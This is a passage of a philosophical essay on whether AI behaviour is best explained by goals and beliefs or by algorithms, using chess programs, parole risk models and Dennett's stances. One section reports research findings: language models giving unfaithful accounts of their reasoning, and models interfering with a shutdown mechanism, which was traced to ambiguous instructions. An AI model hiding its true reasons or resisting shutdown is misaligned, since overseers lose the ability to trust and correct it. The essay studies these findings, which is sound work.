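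Kim's argument could also undermine explanations of an AI system by its algorithm. An activation of 0.5 is itself a higher-level property, which one chip realizes with electric charges and another could realize differently. If the activations exclude content as a cause of the system's behaviour, the charges should exclude the activations too, and an algorithmic explanation would not identify any causes either.

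Kim's own solution was to identify some higher-level states with lower-level ones. If we define a belief by what it does, the belief in a given program may be the pattern of activations that does those things. He thought this worked for beliefs and desires, but not for conscious sensations. It would also work for the goal of Chalmers's thermostat. On this view, the judgement and the activations would not be competing causes.

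The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit reply to Kim without treating the two as identical. Suppose a sealed glass flask cracks because the water in it is boiling. A few particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to crack it, and the boiling adds no further push. But the boiling ensures that some molecules will hit hard enough, and if these ones hadn't, others would have. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation. The boiling is relevant in the way that a computer program is relevant to what a machine does, even though the electrical parts cause everything the machine does.

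In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, List and Menzies answer Kim by treating causes as difference-makers. They conclude that whether the principle in step 4 is true depends on the facts of each case. In the smoke alarm, the exact value *h* = 1 was sufficient for the ring, but the difference-maker was the less specific fact that *h* was above ⅓. In a device that rang only at exactly 1, the exact value would be the difference-maker. Pettit thinks the program model deals with Kim's problem more simply.

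Kim objected that a property which merely ensures that some cause is present gives us information about the real causes but has no causal power of its own. Such information would be enough for Chalmers, because his claim is about explanation. "The water was boiling" is a good explanation of the crack even if the molecules alone caused it.

In the chess program, the judgement "Qf8 will win" programs for the move only if any pattern of activations amounting to that judgement would have led to the move. This depends on the rest of the program, which must have the goal of winning and must not judge another move better. The program might contain a stray pattern that no later step uses, but from which a probe can read that Qf8 wins. Chalmers's principle that content depends on use would exclude this pattern.

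This answer explains very little if we count a state as the judgement only because it leads to Qf8. Molière made fun of doctors who gave a similarly empty explanation, that opium sends people to sleep because it has the power to do so. For the explanation to be informative, the judgement must have other effects that we can check. For example, a program that judges that Qf8 will win should give up a rook if that is needed to make the move possible, and it should stop aiming for the move if the opponent guards f8.

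Program explanation also doesn't favour content over other higher-level properties. Being above ⅓ programs for the smoke alarm's ring, although that property represents nothing. In a chess program that searches, the fact that the search found a forced checkmate after Qf8 might program for the move just as well as any judgement. Jackson and Pettit therefore defend explanations by belief and desire against Kim's argument, but they don't show that we need them.

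It may also be possible to avoid the argument. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett doubts that it is definite enough to be worth asking whether such explanations are causal. He requires only that they could have let us predict the behaviour and that the pattern they describe is not a coincidence. As an example of a coincidence, he describes Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. All of them happen to divide their government into wards, and no other city Joe knows does. This pattern does not explain why he hates Detroit, one of the forty, and it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next city with wards that he visits.

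Bennett thinks we can explain an animal's behaviour by its goal of getting food if it inherited its many ways of getting food because they fed its ancestors, or if it can learn from experience which ones work. Training a neural network seems to meet his conditions too, because training keeps the changes that improve the outputs. But the goal that training selects for may differ from the goal that best fits the system's later behaviour, so the training history doesn't identify the system's reason for a particular action.

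### Using reasons to judge a decision

A prisoner denied parole on a program's advice wants to know whether the decision was justified and whether he should appeal. Zerilli argues in *Explaining machine learning decisions* that the prisoner can often learn this from a short explanation structured as beliefs and a goal, as long as the explanation also lets people predict what the program will do.

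In one of Zerilli's examples, a network receives 80 facts about each prisoner. Its goal is to assign a risk score, and its beliefs include the generalizations it learned in training. Very roughly, these might be that offenders over 21 whose offence rates above 8 out of 10 for seriousness are high risk, and that well-behaved prisoners are low risk. Anyone who knows these rules can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. If the network instead treated the prisoner's Hispanic heritage and his sister's conviction for picketing as signs of criminality, that alone would be grounds for a legal challenge.

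Zerilli also appeals to the way we treat people. When a town council bans tall buildings, residents ask which considerations mattered most to the majority. They don't ask for scans of the members' brains. The council answers in terms of what it believes and wants. If a machine does a job that people used to do, we should judge its decisions by the same kind of explanation unless there is a special reason not to.

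He accepts that this is sometimes not enough. A medical system may learn that patients with asthma are more likely to recover from pneumonia. Knowing that it "believes" this does not tell a doctor whether to follow its advice. She also needs to know that the correlation exists because hospitals treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia more aggressively.

The goal adds little to the explanation in most of Zerilli's examples. He admits that the goal of a system trained to reproduce correct answers comes close to "do what it does". The beliefs add more, but the word "belief" may be optional. In one of his cases, a network told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. He describes this as a belief that snow indicates a wolf, but "the snow made it answer 'wolf'" would expose the mistake just as well. He accepts that explanations without beliefs and desires can also justify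 a decision if they are short and predict accurately. His argument is therefore a good defence of leaving out detail, but a weaker defence of Chalmers's claim that an algorithmic explanation cannot explain why a system acted.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to simplified explanations of black box models. If an explanation agreed with the original model in every case, she argues, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them. For decisions with serious consequences, she recommends models that people can read directly.

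Zerilli replies that an explanation doesn't mislead people just because it is idealized. He considers a parole program that uses criminal history and age, which both correlate with race in the data, but not race itself. An explanation that cites race might predict the scores accurately. He concedes that this explanation would be somewhat misleading, but thinks it would still be valuable because it would identify a real pattern in who gets high scores.

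The prisoner has good reason to side with Rudin. Changing the race in his file would leave his score the same, but removing two old convictions might lower it. A lawyer who argued that the program had looked at his race would be wrong, whereas one who argued that it relied on records shaped by unfair policing could have a case. Zerilli says that we must know that the factors we cite really operated, but he tests this by whether they predict the outcome. Here, race predicts the score without operating in the program. Similarly, Davidson's driver had a reason to signal but was waving, so that reason fits the action but did not produce it.

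### When a system gives its own reasons

Zerilli assumed that the systems he discussed were too simple to have deceptive motives, which is reasonable for a program that sorts prisoners by risk. But language models can write explanations of their own behaviour that are false even without any intent to deceive. Chalmers considers their written reasoning as a possible record of their thoughts, because it is already in sentences. He notes that it is often unfaithful, though, citing evidence from Turpin and colleagues (2023) that models give false accounts of why they chose an answer.

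In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason in writing before they answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, they took this as evidence that it had used the hint, and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, both models mentioned it in fewer than half of these cases.

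An explanation that omits the hint may contain no false statements. A model might reconsider its answer because of the hint and then find a sound argument for the new one. But the answer would not have changed without the hint, so a reader who saw only the argument would misunderstand why it changed. The researchers found the hint's effect by changing the input and comparing the outputs, without looking inside the models.

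Lindsey and colleagues used circuit tracing to see how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, which let them compare the model's account of its addition with what happened inside it. One path through the network computed a rough estimate of the sum. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Only one in any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so the estimate and the last digit together were enough to give 95.

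When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method that children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. That method correctly justifies the answer of 95, but the algorithmic explanation showed that the model had not used it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and separately learned to do it.

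Researchers can also be wrong about a system's reasons when they assume a motive. Some language models interfered with a mechanism that was about to shut them down in the middle of a task, and one explanation was self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, noticed that the instructions left it unclear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they clarified this, the interference stopped.

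If the models had been trying to survive, clearer instructions should have made little difference. The result therefore favours the explanation that they were trying to finish the task as they understood it, at least for the models and situation tested.

This case supports Chalmers more than the sum does. The explanation that survived still describes what the models were trying to do, and it led to a different prediction from its rival. It's hard to see how a list of activations alone would have led anyone to reword the instructions. But the test was a simple search for what made a difference to the behaviour, and without it the wrong motive would have looked just as convincing.

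### What a log of reasons would need

Chalmers proposes linking each attitude in a thought log to the earlier attitudes that played a substantial role in forming it, which he calls "reason logging". In the chess example, a link would run from the judgement that Qf8 will win to the goal of playing that move.

To build such a log, researchers would first have to read whole propositions from a network, together with the attitude the system takes to each. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024) that does part of this. One probe finds the names mentioned in a text, another finds the countries, and a third matches each name to its country. Together they can produce an entry such as "Greg lives in Italy". But training these probes requires knowing which facts are true. How to train a probe for goals is much less clear, because researchers would need an independent way to know the system's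 goals.

They would also have to show that the links are real. Chalmers discusses an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. It also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, as we would expect if the model's belief about the tower were a reason for its travel advice. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The change may therefore have affected something narrower than a belief about where the tower is.

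Researchers could lower the chess program's credence that Qf8 will win from 0.8 to 0.2 and check whether the program drops the goal of moving there. They could then raise its credence that another move will win and check whether it prefers that one. If lowering the credence made the program choose moves at random, the judgement would have affected the choice as the climber's thought affected his grip, and the log should not present it as a reason.

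Some causes of a system's behaviour should not be logged as its reasons. Chalmers mentions a feature in a language model that is active when the model flatters the user. The feature may well help to produce the flattery. But a person can flatter people habitually without thinking of it as flattery, and the same may be true of a model. Logging that the model wanted to flatter the user would require evidence that it had that goal. Without that evidence, the feature belongs in what Chalmers calls mechanism logging.

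A faithful log of the sum 36 + 59 would leave out the carried 1. It might list the two numbers, the goal of adding them and the answer, while the two paths would appear in the mechanism log. If we ask why the last digit was 5, we can answer only in terms of the network's weights. A person who simply knows that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5 can't give a further reason for thinking so either. Davidson notes that when people say they did something "for no reason", they often mean that they had no reason beyond wanting to do it.

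## Does an algorithmic explanation miss generalizations?

Chalmers also objects that an algorithmic explanation may miss generalizations. Philosophers of mind have offered many examples since the 1970s, and one of the first was about a chess program.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies for predicting the moves of a chess-playing computer. He called them stances.

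From the physical stance, we would start from the machine's physical state and follow the electricity from the keyboard to the printed reply. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be pointless labour. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing. From the design stance, we would assume that every part does its job and follow the program's instructions. The parts could be as small as transistors or as large as a component that proposes strategies. From the intentional stance, we would ask which move is the most rational, given the rules of chess and the program's goals and information about the position.

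A prediction from the design stance fails if the machine breaks down. A prediction from the intentional stance also fails if the program is badly designed, or if the person making the prediction is too weak a player to find the best move. Dennett thought that the physical stance suits someone repairing the computer, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the intentional stance suits someone playing against it.

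Algorithmic explanations belong mostly to the design stance, although nobody designed the steps in BT4, the Leela network. In 1971, Dennett wrote that the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Today anyone can predict BT4's next move by running a copy. The intentional stance is less exact. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) claimed only that it narrows the many legal moves in a typical position to the few worth considering, which he estimated at perhaps half a dozen. If exact prediction were all that mattered, we would have no reason to mention the program's goals. But Dennett argued in the same paper that even a perfect predictor could miss something.

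### Martians who can predict everything

Dennett was answering an objection from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose Martians arrive who are so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of particles and can calculate the Dow Jones index's closing value days in advance, and they never need to treat anyone as having beliefs. If we attribute beliefs only because we are too limited to do the physics, then from the Martians' point of view we wouldn't be believers.

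Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something perfectly objective. In his example, they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, and they predict every movement of his fingers as he dials and every vibration of his vocal cords as he speaks. But countless other movements, by him or by someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have missed a real pattern. Dennett compared them to someone who studies an engine without realizing that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

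The same is true of the chess program. The opponent's reply to Qf8 doesn't depend on which program chose the move, or on whether the program sends it as text, lights up a square on a screen or pushes the queen with a robot arm. A Martian who followed the electric charges in one computer could predict the whole game without noticing that the reply would be the same in all these cases.

Dennett then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They hear Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing his boss to dinner, and she tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation, which has to establish, for instance,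 that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian, which would not understand how anyone could know that the person who got out of the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

Dennett admitted that the story has a flaw. A Martian who enters a contest already treats its rival as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, so it's hard to see why it doesn't treat the caller the same way. He suggested that the human could avoid this by disguising themselves as a Martian, but he also thought the flaw showed that any being that makes predictions and communicates them has to take the intentional stance at least towards itself.

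The human can predict the arrival from a few words because the caller will get around most obstacles on the way. If one shop is closed, he will probably try another. Similarly, we can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner even if we can't predict any of its moves, because it will adapt to whatever the beginner does. We can't learn this from the activations in one game.

However, a Martian could calculate the outcomes of thousands of possible games, notice that they all end the same way, and conclude that "this program ends up winning", without saying that the program *wants* to win. Dennett's example therefore shows that the physics of one game doesn't reveal the pattern, but not, as he thought, that we can describe the pattern only in terms of beliefs and desires. He later connected the reality of such patterns with how much they let us shorten a description.

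### A peg and an emergency call

Hilary Putnam gave a simpler example in a 1975 essay, "Philosophy and Our Mental Life". A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg measuring 15/16 of an inch along each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of each face is about 1.33 inches. Someone could try to explain this by calculating the path of every atom in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be either no explanation or a very bad one, because it hides the relevant facts, which are that the peg and the board are rigid and that the peg's shape fits one hole but not the other. Those facts explain the result whether the peg is made of wood, brass or plastic.

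Chess programs have rigid limits of this kind too. A bishop that starts on a light square never reaches a dark one, because bishops move diagonally. We could derive this for BT4 from its weights and the software that rejects illegal moves, yet miss that it holds for every program that plays by the rules.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a Canadian cognitive scientist, argued in his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition* that many regularities in human behaviour require a description of what people's states are about. Suppose a pedestrian sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9 and then 1. We can be almost certain that he will dial 1 again, because he has seen an emergency, wants help and knows that the emergency number is 911. He could have learned of the crash by seeing it, hearing it or being told about it, and he could have learned the number in many ways. These events share no physical property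 that would let us predict the next digit, but according to Pylyshyn they do share the beliefs they led him to form.

A chess program might likewise receive the position as a list of the pieces on each square, a language model as a list of the moves so far, and another system as a photograph of the board. If all three play Qf8, the regularity holds across all three kinds of input. Pylyshyn would say that they all represent the same position. But we could also say that all three inputs came from the same position, which is a fact about the inputs' causes, not their content.

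### When one mechanism covers the same cases

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argued that when we could also explain each action chemically, we are entitled to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so groups together cases that no single mechanism covers. He called this the unity condition.

Suppose a sea animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal might stalk, dig or climb, depending on what it sees and smells. The only thing these situations have in common is that the animal can do something to get food, or that they closely resemble situations in which it can. The resemblance is included because the animal sometimes makes mistakes. Bennett thought it legitimate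 to mention wants and beliefs in the second animal's case, but he thought a thermostat's behaviour too simple to justify this.

The condition can also help us decide *what* an animal wants. A monkey's cry might be meant to make its companions climb a tree, or to make them believe that a leopard is nearby. Bennett would look for cases where the companions could use the warning in other ways. If the monkey calls in those cases too, this favours the second interpretation. We could test in the same way whether a chess program aims to win or only to capture as many pieces as possible, by looking at its moves in positions where a capture loses the game.

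On a strict reading of Bennett's condition, we would have no reason to say what a chess program wants if it chooses its moves by search. The search is one short procedure that produces all the program's winning moves. It isn't a simple link between a stimulus and a movement, but it is a single mechanism that covers the same cases. Such a program seems to meet the condition at first because no one feature of the board comes before all its winning moves, and the moves have little in common except that they help to win.

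Comparing a chess program that searches with programs that don't might give us a reason to mention representations. All these programs play the move with the highest score, but so does a program trained to lose. To cover only the programs that play to win, we have to add that they give higher scores to moves that are more likely to win. This is still a fact about their scores and about chess, and it doesn't mention what any state represents.

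Bennett's argument about the animal has the same gap. He showed that we need the concept of *getting food* to group the animal's actions, and concluded that we may include this concept in the animal's wants and beliefs. Someone who rejects representations could use the concept to group the actions without attributing it to the animal.

### Stich's theory without content

Dennett, Putnam, Pylyshyn and Bennett all show that we sometimes need a less detailed description, but none of their examples shows that the description has to mention content. Putnam's peg makes this especially clear, since the peg doesn't represent anything. Stephen Stich, an American philosopher, developed this reply into a theory of psychology, the syntactic theory of mind, in his 1983 book *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*.

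*Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax* (Stich 2011, first published in 1991) summarizes the theory. A psychologist chooses a set of abstract sentences and pairs them with types of brain state so that the causal relations among the states mirror the formal relations among the sentences. The pairing can differ from person to person. The laws of psychology then refer to brain states only by their sentences, regardless of what the sentences might mean.

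In the chess program, we could use *W* and *M* as labels and state this rule:

*If a system has a goal-like state labelled W and a belief-like state labelled "if M then W", and no stronger rival, it tends to form a goal-like state labelled M.*

We might think of *W* as winning and *M* as playing Qf8, but we can apply the rule without knowing this. The belief-like state could be a single number in a table in one program and a pattern across a thousand activations in another. Each program would have its own key linking the labels to its states. The rule therefore covers programs of different designs, as supporters of algorithmic explanation need it to.

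Stich also claimed that such a theory captures *more* generalizations than a theory based on content. He thought that when we say what someone believes, we judge how similar their state is to one of our own. This similarity depends on several things, including what the state causes, what else the person believes and what their words refer to. Which of these matters most depends on the context, so there is often no definite answer about what someone believes. We find it especially hard to say what young children, animals and people with brain damage believe, so a science based on content would have difficulty including them.

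Stich's best-known example is Mrs T, an elderly woman losing her memory. He describes her in *Replies to Critics* as based on a real person. As a young woman, she was deeply shocked by the assassination of President McKinley in 1901. Shortly before she died, she could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but not whether assassinated people die or even what death is. Stich thought we would no longer say she believed that McKinley was assassinated. But Aydede (1993) explains in *Syntax, Content, and Functionalism* that Stich imagined telling her, "If McKinley was assassinated, then he is buried in Ohio." If she replied that he must be buried there, she would be following an ordinary pattern of inference. A syntactic theory could include her, because the pattern depends only on the form of the sentences.

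A language model might be in a similar condition. Suppose it always infers from "this is checkmate" that the game is over, but can't say whether the king can still escape. We might hesitate to say it believes the position is checkmate, but the syntactic rule would still predict its inference.

Classifying states by content can also group very different ones together. If a friend told both Stich and Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, that there was a fat cat in the room, both would come to believe it. But many sights and sounds would give this belief to Stich and not to Keller. Stich classifies states by what he calls their *fat* syntax, which includes their causal links with stimuli and behaviour as well as with one another, so his state and Keller's belong to different types. If the mind works by syntax, he argued, its laws will often distinguish states with the same content.

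### Fodor's answer

Jerry Fodor accepted that mental processes respond only to syntax, but he still thought that the laws of psychology are about content. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, quotes Fodor's analogy with height. Tall parents tend to have tall children, and genes explain why. Height doesn't appear in the genetic explanation, but the generalization about height is still true. Similarly, several computational processes might produce the same psychological effect, and only a law about content would cover them all.

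Devitt agreed with Fodor that psychology needs content, but not with this way of defending it. He warned that anyone could save a discredited idea by saying that it belongs to a different level. A higher level is justified only if it explains something the lower one doesn't, and if we have a plausible account of how the lower level gives rise to it. Height passes this test, since we can measure it without knowing anything about genes. For content to pass it in the chess program, we would have to find a generalization about what the program's states stand for that we couldn't state with Stich's labels.

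The labels also may not be purely syntactic. Devitt uses "syntactic" only for relations among representations, such as that between an active sentence and its passive form. Stich's fat syntax also includes relations to stimuli and behaviour. According to Aydede, Devitt thought those further relations would fix a kind of meaning. Chalmers's principles of information and use lead to a similar result.

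### Egan and Aydede against Stich

Egan (1989), in *What's Wrong with the Syntactic Theory of Mind*, rejected Stich's claim that his syntactic theory captures more generalizations than theories based on content. She argued that theories based on content can state every psychological generalization that syntactic theories can, and can easily explain a large class of regularities in behaviour that syntactic theories seem unable to explain.

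BT4 and a language model that plays chess in text might show such a regularity. Their states have different causes and effects, so fat syntax would put them in different classes, as it does with Keller's state and Stich's. Yet both programs might tend to attack f8 when nothing guards it, and we have to mention f8 to state what they have in common. Stich could drop the links with inputs and outputs and use only the relations among the states, but then very little would connect the labels with chess.

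Aydede argued that if the vagueness of content is a problem, the syntactic theory has the same problem. The rule about *W* and *M* works for any labels, so it doesn't determine which state should have which label. For that we need more specific rules, such as a syntactic version of "anyone who believes that something is a cow tends to believe that it is an animal".

But then the difficulty with Mrs T returns. An obvious rule for the label "assassinated" would connect it with "dead", and she no longer makes this connection. If the rule helps to define the label, the label may no longer apply to her state. If we drop the rule, we have less to identify the state by. Stich could say that a state needs to fit only a good number of the rules, but without a clear threshold, his classification would be vague too. The same problem would arise with two chess networks that have learned different openings,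 because we would have to decide which of their many different connections matter.

Aydede argues that any faults in the content-based theory are shared by the syntactic one, though he doesn't think content has all the faults that Stich finds in it. This removes Stich's main reason for preferring syntax, but it doesn't give us a reason to prefer content. Someone who claims only that we can do *without* content needs the syntactic theory only to be as good as the content-based one.

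Applying the theory to neural networks raises a further problem. Stich was thinking of a mind that works like a conventional computer, and he thought neither his theory nor Fodor's would fit comfortably with neural networks. If a network has no states that behave like separate sentences, nobody can attach Stich's labels to it. A supporter of algorithmic explanation would then need another coarse description, such as the procedures that researchers test by causal abstraction.

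### Stich's second thoughts

Stich became less certain over time, and by the 1990s, according to his *Replies to Critics*, he thought it was still undecided whether a successful science could use content. He went further in his reply to a later paper, in which Egan defended a role for content as a gloss on computational theories.

Stich's first response was that two different kinds of content might be involved. Everyday content depends on a person's other beliefs, but in a computational theory of vision, a state gets its content from the feature of the surroundings that it tracks. Mrs T's memory loss would have little or no effect on this tracking, so the theory would describe her vision in the same way before and after her illness. Stich's old arguments could therefore be right about everyday content without applying to the kind used in theories of vision.

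He then also conceded that even everyday content seemed to have a role in psychology. Research on errors of judgement and on autism refers constantly to beliefs and desires, and he considered it real science. In 1983, he had expected all serious psychology to turn gradually into computational theories, but this hadn't happened. He was cautious about the concession because nobody had studied closely what these researchers mean by "belief", and he was puzzled that they succeed with such a vague notion. He had also come to doubt his own examples, since they depended on the intuitions of a few philosophers and students.

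This concession about people is important, but it matters less for AI systems. Researchers can read every state of BT4. Psychologists can't do that with a brain, so they may talk about beliefs partly because they have nothing better. The success of psychology shows that a science can use beliefs and desires, but not that a science with full access to the mechanism would need them.

### Success and failure

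Nicholas Shea, a British philosopher, thinks content adds to an explanation even if we can have a coarse description without it. In his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, he argues that content explains why a system succeeds or fails, because it relates the system's internal states to things outside it.

Suppose that one of the program's states is normally active only when nothing guards f8, and that this state leads it to play Qf8. In one game, f8 is unguarded and the move wins. In another, a bishop guards f8 but a fault in the input hides it, so the state becomes active, the program plays the same move and the bishop takes the queen. The activations and operations are the same in both games, but the state is accurate about f8 only in the first.

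Like Millière and Buckner, Shea requires the system to use the state's relation to the outside world. He adds that the system must use this relation for a task it can accomplish in a range of circumstances, and that a process such as natural selection or learning must have favoured the task's outcome. A trained chess network seems to meet these conditions.

A defender of algorithmic explanation can describe both games without the words "right" and "wrong". They can say that the input left out the bishop, the state became active and the queen moved to a guarded square. For a single failure, this explanation may be more useful, because an engineer can see from it that the input needs repair.

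Content is more useful when we compare systems. We might want to say, for example, that BT4, the language model and the system that reads photographs all tend to lose pieces when they are wrong about which squares are guarded. Their states have different causes, effects and physical forms, but we can group them together because each is correct under the same condition, that nothing guards f8. This grouping is not simply a coarser version of Stich's, because his labels group states by what they do inside the system.

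The same holds for Stich's own example. Keller's belief about the cat and Stich's would interact differently with their other mental states, so syntax may be the better guide to what each of them thinks next. But if there is no cat, both will fail if they try to pick it up, and grouping their beliefs together helps to predict that.

The more connections a system has with its surroundings, the more specific its content is. Dennett pointed out that the mechanism of a simple thermostat could also control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If we gave it eyes, information about geography and the job of buying its own fuel, it could work in fewer and fewer other places. A chess program is somewhere in between, because it could play any game with the same structure as chess, even with other names and pieces, but could do little else.

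Shea's argument supports attributing representations to a program, but not beliefs and desires in particular. A state can be right or wrong about the square f8 without being part of anything like a person's beliefs. Saying that the program scores moves by their chance of winning may be enough to explain why its successes matter to the game.

### Do different realizations matter?

Most of these arguments assume that it matters when systems of different kinds do the same thing. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and Jaegwon Kim questioned what follows from it in a 1992 paper. He compared mental states to jade, a name for two different minerals. If we find that one of them is green, we have no reason to expect the other to be green too. Kim thought that if a belief had truly different physical forms in different creatures, we would likewise have no reason to expect it to obey the same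 laws in all of them. If it does obey the same laws, the different forms must have something relevant in common.

Chess programs show what generalization an algorithmic explanation might miss. Suppose BT4 gives up a rook to reach a winning position. We can reasonably guess that a program of another design would do the same if we know that developers trained or wrote both to win, and that both usually do. BT4's move alone would not justify that guess. The generalization is safest where training pushed both programs towards winning play, and less safe in unusual positions, where they may choose different moves. Similarly, Putnam's pegs behave alike because they are all rigid, whatever they are made of.

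Elliott Sober objected in 1999 to a different part of the argument. He agreed that Putnam's explanation of the peg is more general. But an account of the atoms explains the same event in more detail, and he saw no objective reason why generality should always count for more than depth. An account can explain an event even if it gives more detail than the listener wanted. Sober would presumably treat BT4 the same way. A chess commentator may want to know what strong programs have in common, and an engineer may want to know why this one lost a queen.

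Chalmers is a pluralist about explanation, so he could accept Sober's point, but it weakens the charge that an algorithmic explanation *misses* something. If only our interests decide how general an explanation should be, the charge means little more than that some people would like a more general one.

### The right amount of detail

One answer to Sober is that once we have chosen what to explain, our interests no longer decide how much detail the explanation needs. The philosopher Stephen Yablo made this point in 1992 with a pigeon trained to peck only at red things. The pigeon pecks at a scarlet triangle. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have been too, so saying that it pecked because the triangle was scarlet gives too much detail. Saying that it pecked because the triangle was coloured gives too little, because it wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. Saying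 that it pecked because the triangle was red gives the right amount. Yablo called this proportionality.

James Woodward, an American philosopher of science, connects the idea with interventions. We should describe a cause so that changing it, as described, changes the effect, and so that we leave out differences that have no influence on the effect. This is close to the idea of a difference-maker, but it is also a rule for choosing how much detail to include. In chess, the right amount changes with the question:

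| What we want to explain | A description that fits |
|---|---|
| Qf8 received exactly this score | The weights and activations that produced the score |
| The program played Qf8 and no other move | Qf8 had the highest score |
| Programs of several designs keep finding winning moves | They give higher scores to moves that win |
| Programs of several designs lose queens on f8 | They treat the square as unguarded when it isn't |

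An algorithmic explanation works well for the first two rows. The third needs a coarse generalization about scores and winning, but it doesn't have to mention content. Content is most useful in the fourth row, because the programs share no internal procedure and their errors are similar only in relation to the board.

Proportionality also counts against some explanations that cite goals. Suppose moving a rook to d8 would also have won. The goal of winning then can't explain why the program played Qf8 rather than the rook move, because it fits both. We would need to cite a difference between the moves, such as a higher score for Qf8. The goal is more useful for explaining why a program gives up a rook in one game and refuses a draw in another, since both decisions help it win.

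Even then, the program has to respond to what helps it win. When a Leela network's habits override its look-ahead, the move results from those habits, and the goal of winning doesn't explain it.

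## Can the gain from ascribing goals and beliefs be measured?

Dennett used the Martians to argue that someone who predicts everything can still miss a real pattern. But we also need a way to tell real patterns from imaginary ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposed that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than a full list, whether or not anyone has found that description. If he is right, we can ask how much a description in terms of goals and beliefs shortens the record of an AI system's behaviour, and whether an algorithmic description would shorten it just as much.

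### Shorter descriptions

Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 dots that form five black bars on a white background. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the printing is perfect, we can instead send a short rule, "ten black dots, ten white dots, and so on". If nine dots are wrong, we can send the rule and a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about ten bits, so the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. If half the dots are wrong, the rule saves nothing, and Dennett thinks it is then misleading to say the bars are still there.

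If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of the 225 exceptions would be longer than the picture. But a code that takes advantage of errors being rarer than correct dots needs only about 730 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. So the bars are still a real pattern, though a weak one.

We often don't need to correct the errors. Dennett imagines two people who bet on what comes next in a series. One uses a simple pattern and expects many mistakes, and the other uses a complicated pattern and expects few. Both can get rich, and which pattern is better depends on how much errors cost and how much work the predictions take.

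He applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. People have shown how to build a computer out of patterns in this grid, and that computer could play chess. A version that can also copy itself would take about ten trillion cells. We could predict the computer's next chess move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell. We could also predict it by looking for a good chess move, which risks some error but takes far less work.

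However, Dennett also describes a step between the cells and the goals. Once we recognize the cells as a computer, we can describe its symbols and machine states and follow its program. This description is already far shorter than a list of cells, and it doesn't mention goals. To find out what goals add, we have to compare a description that uses them with the description of the program, not with the list of cells.

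Such comparisons are possible because shortening a record is equivalent to predicting it well. If a model gives an event probability *p*, an ideal code can record that event in −log₂ *p* bits. Recording a choice between two equally likely options takes 1 bit. If a model gives the chosen option a probability of 0.9, recording the choice takes only about 0.15 bits, a saving of 0.85 bits. Strictly, we should also count the bits needed to state the model.

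### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, made goals compete directly with mechanical descriptions. They call a system a device if we describe it as a mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The same system can be both. They combine many possible devices into one prediction and many possible agents into another:

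*M*_d = Σ *w*_d · *P*(actions | inputs, device *d*)
*M*_g = Σ *w*_u · *P*(actions | inputs, agent with goal *u*)

Each weight *w* is the probability of a hypothesis before any evidence. In one version, a device's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so complicated devices start at a disadvantage. If agents and devices are equally likely overall at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

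*P*(agent | history) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. Each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons and usually took the best step towards it. The devices reacted only to their last move and to what was directly in front of them. The table gives −ln *P* for each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

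| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

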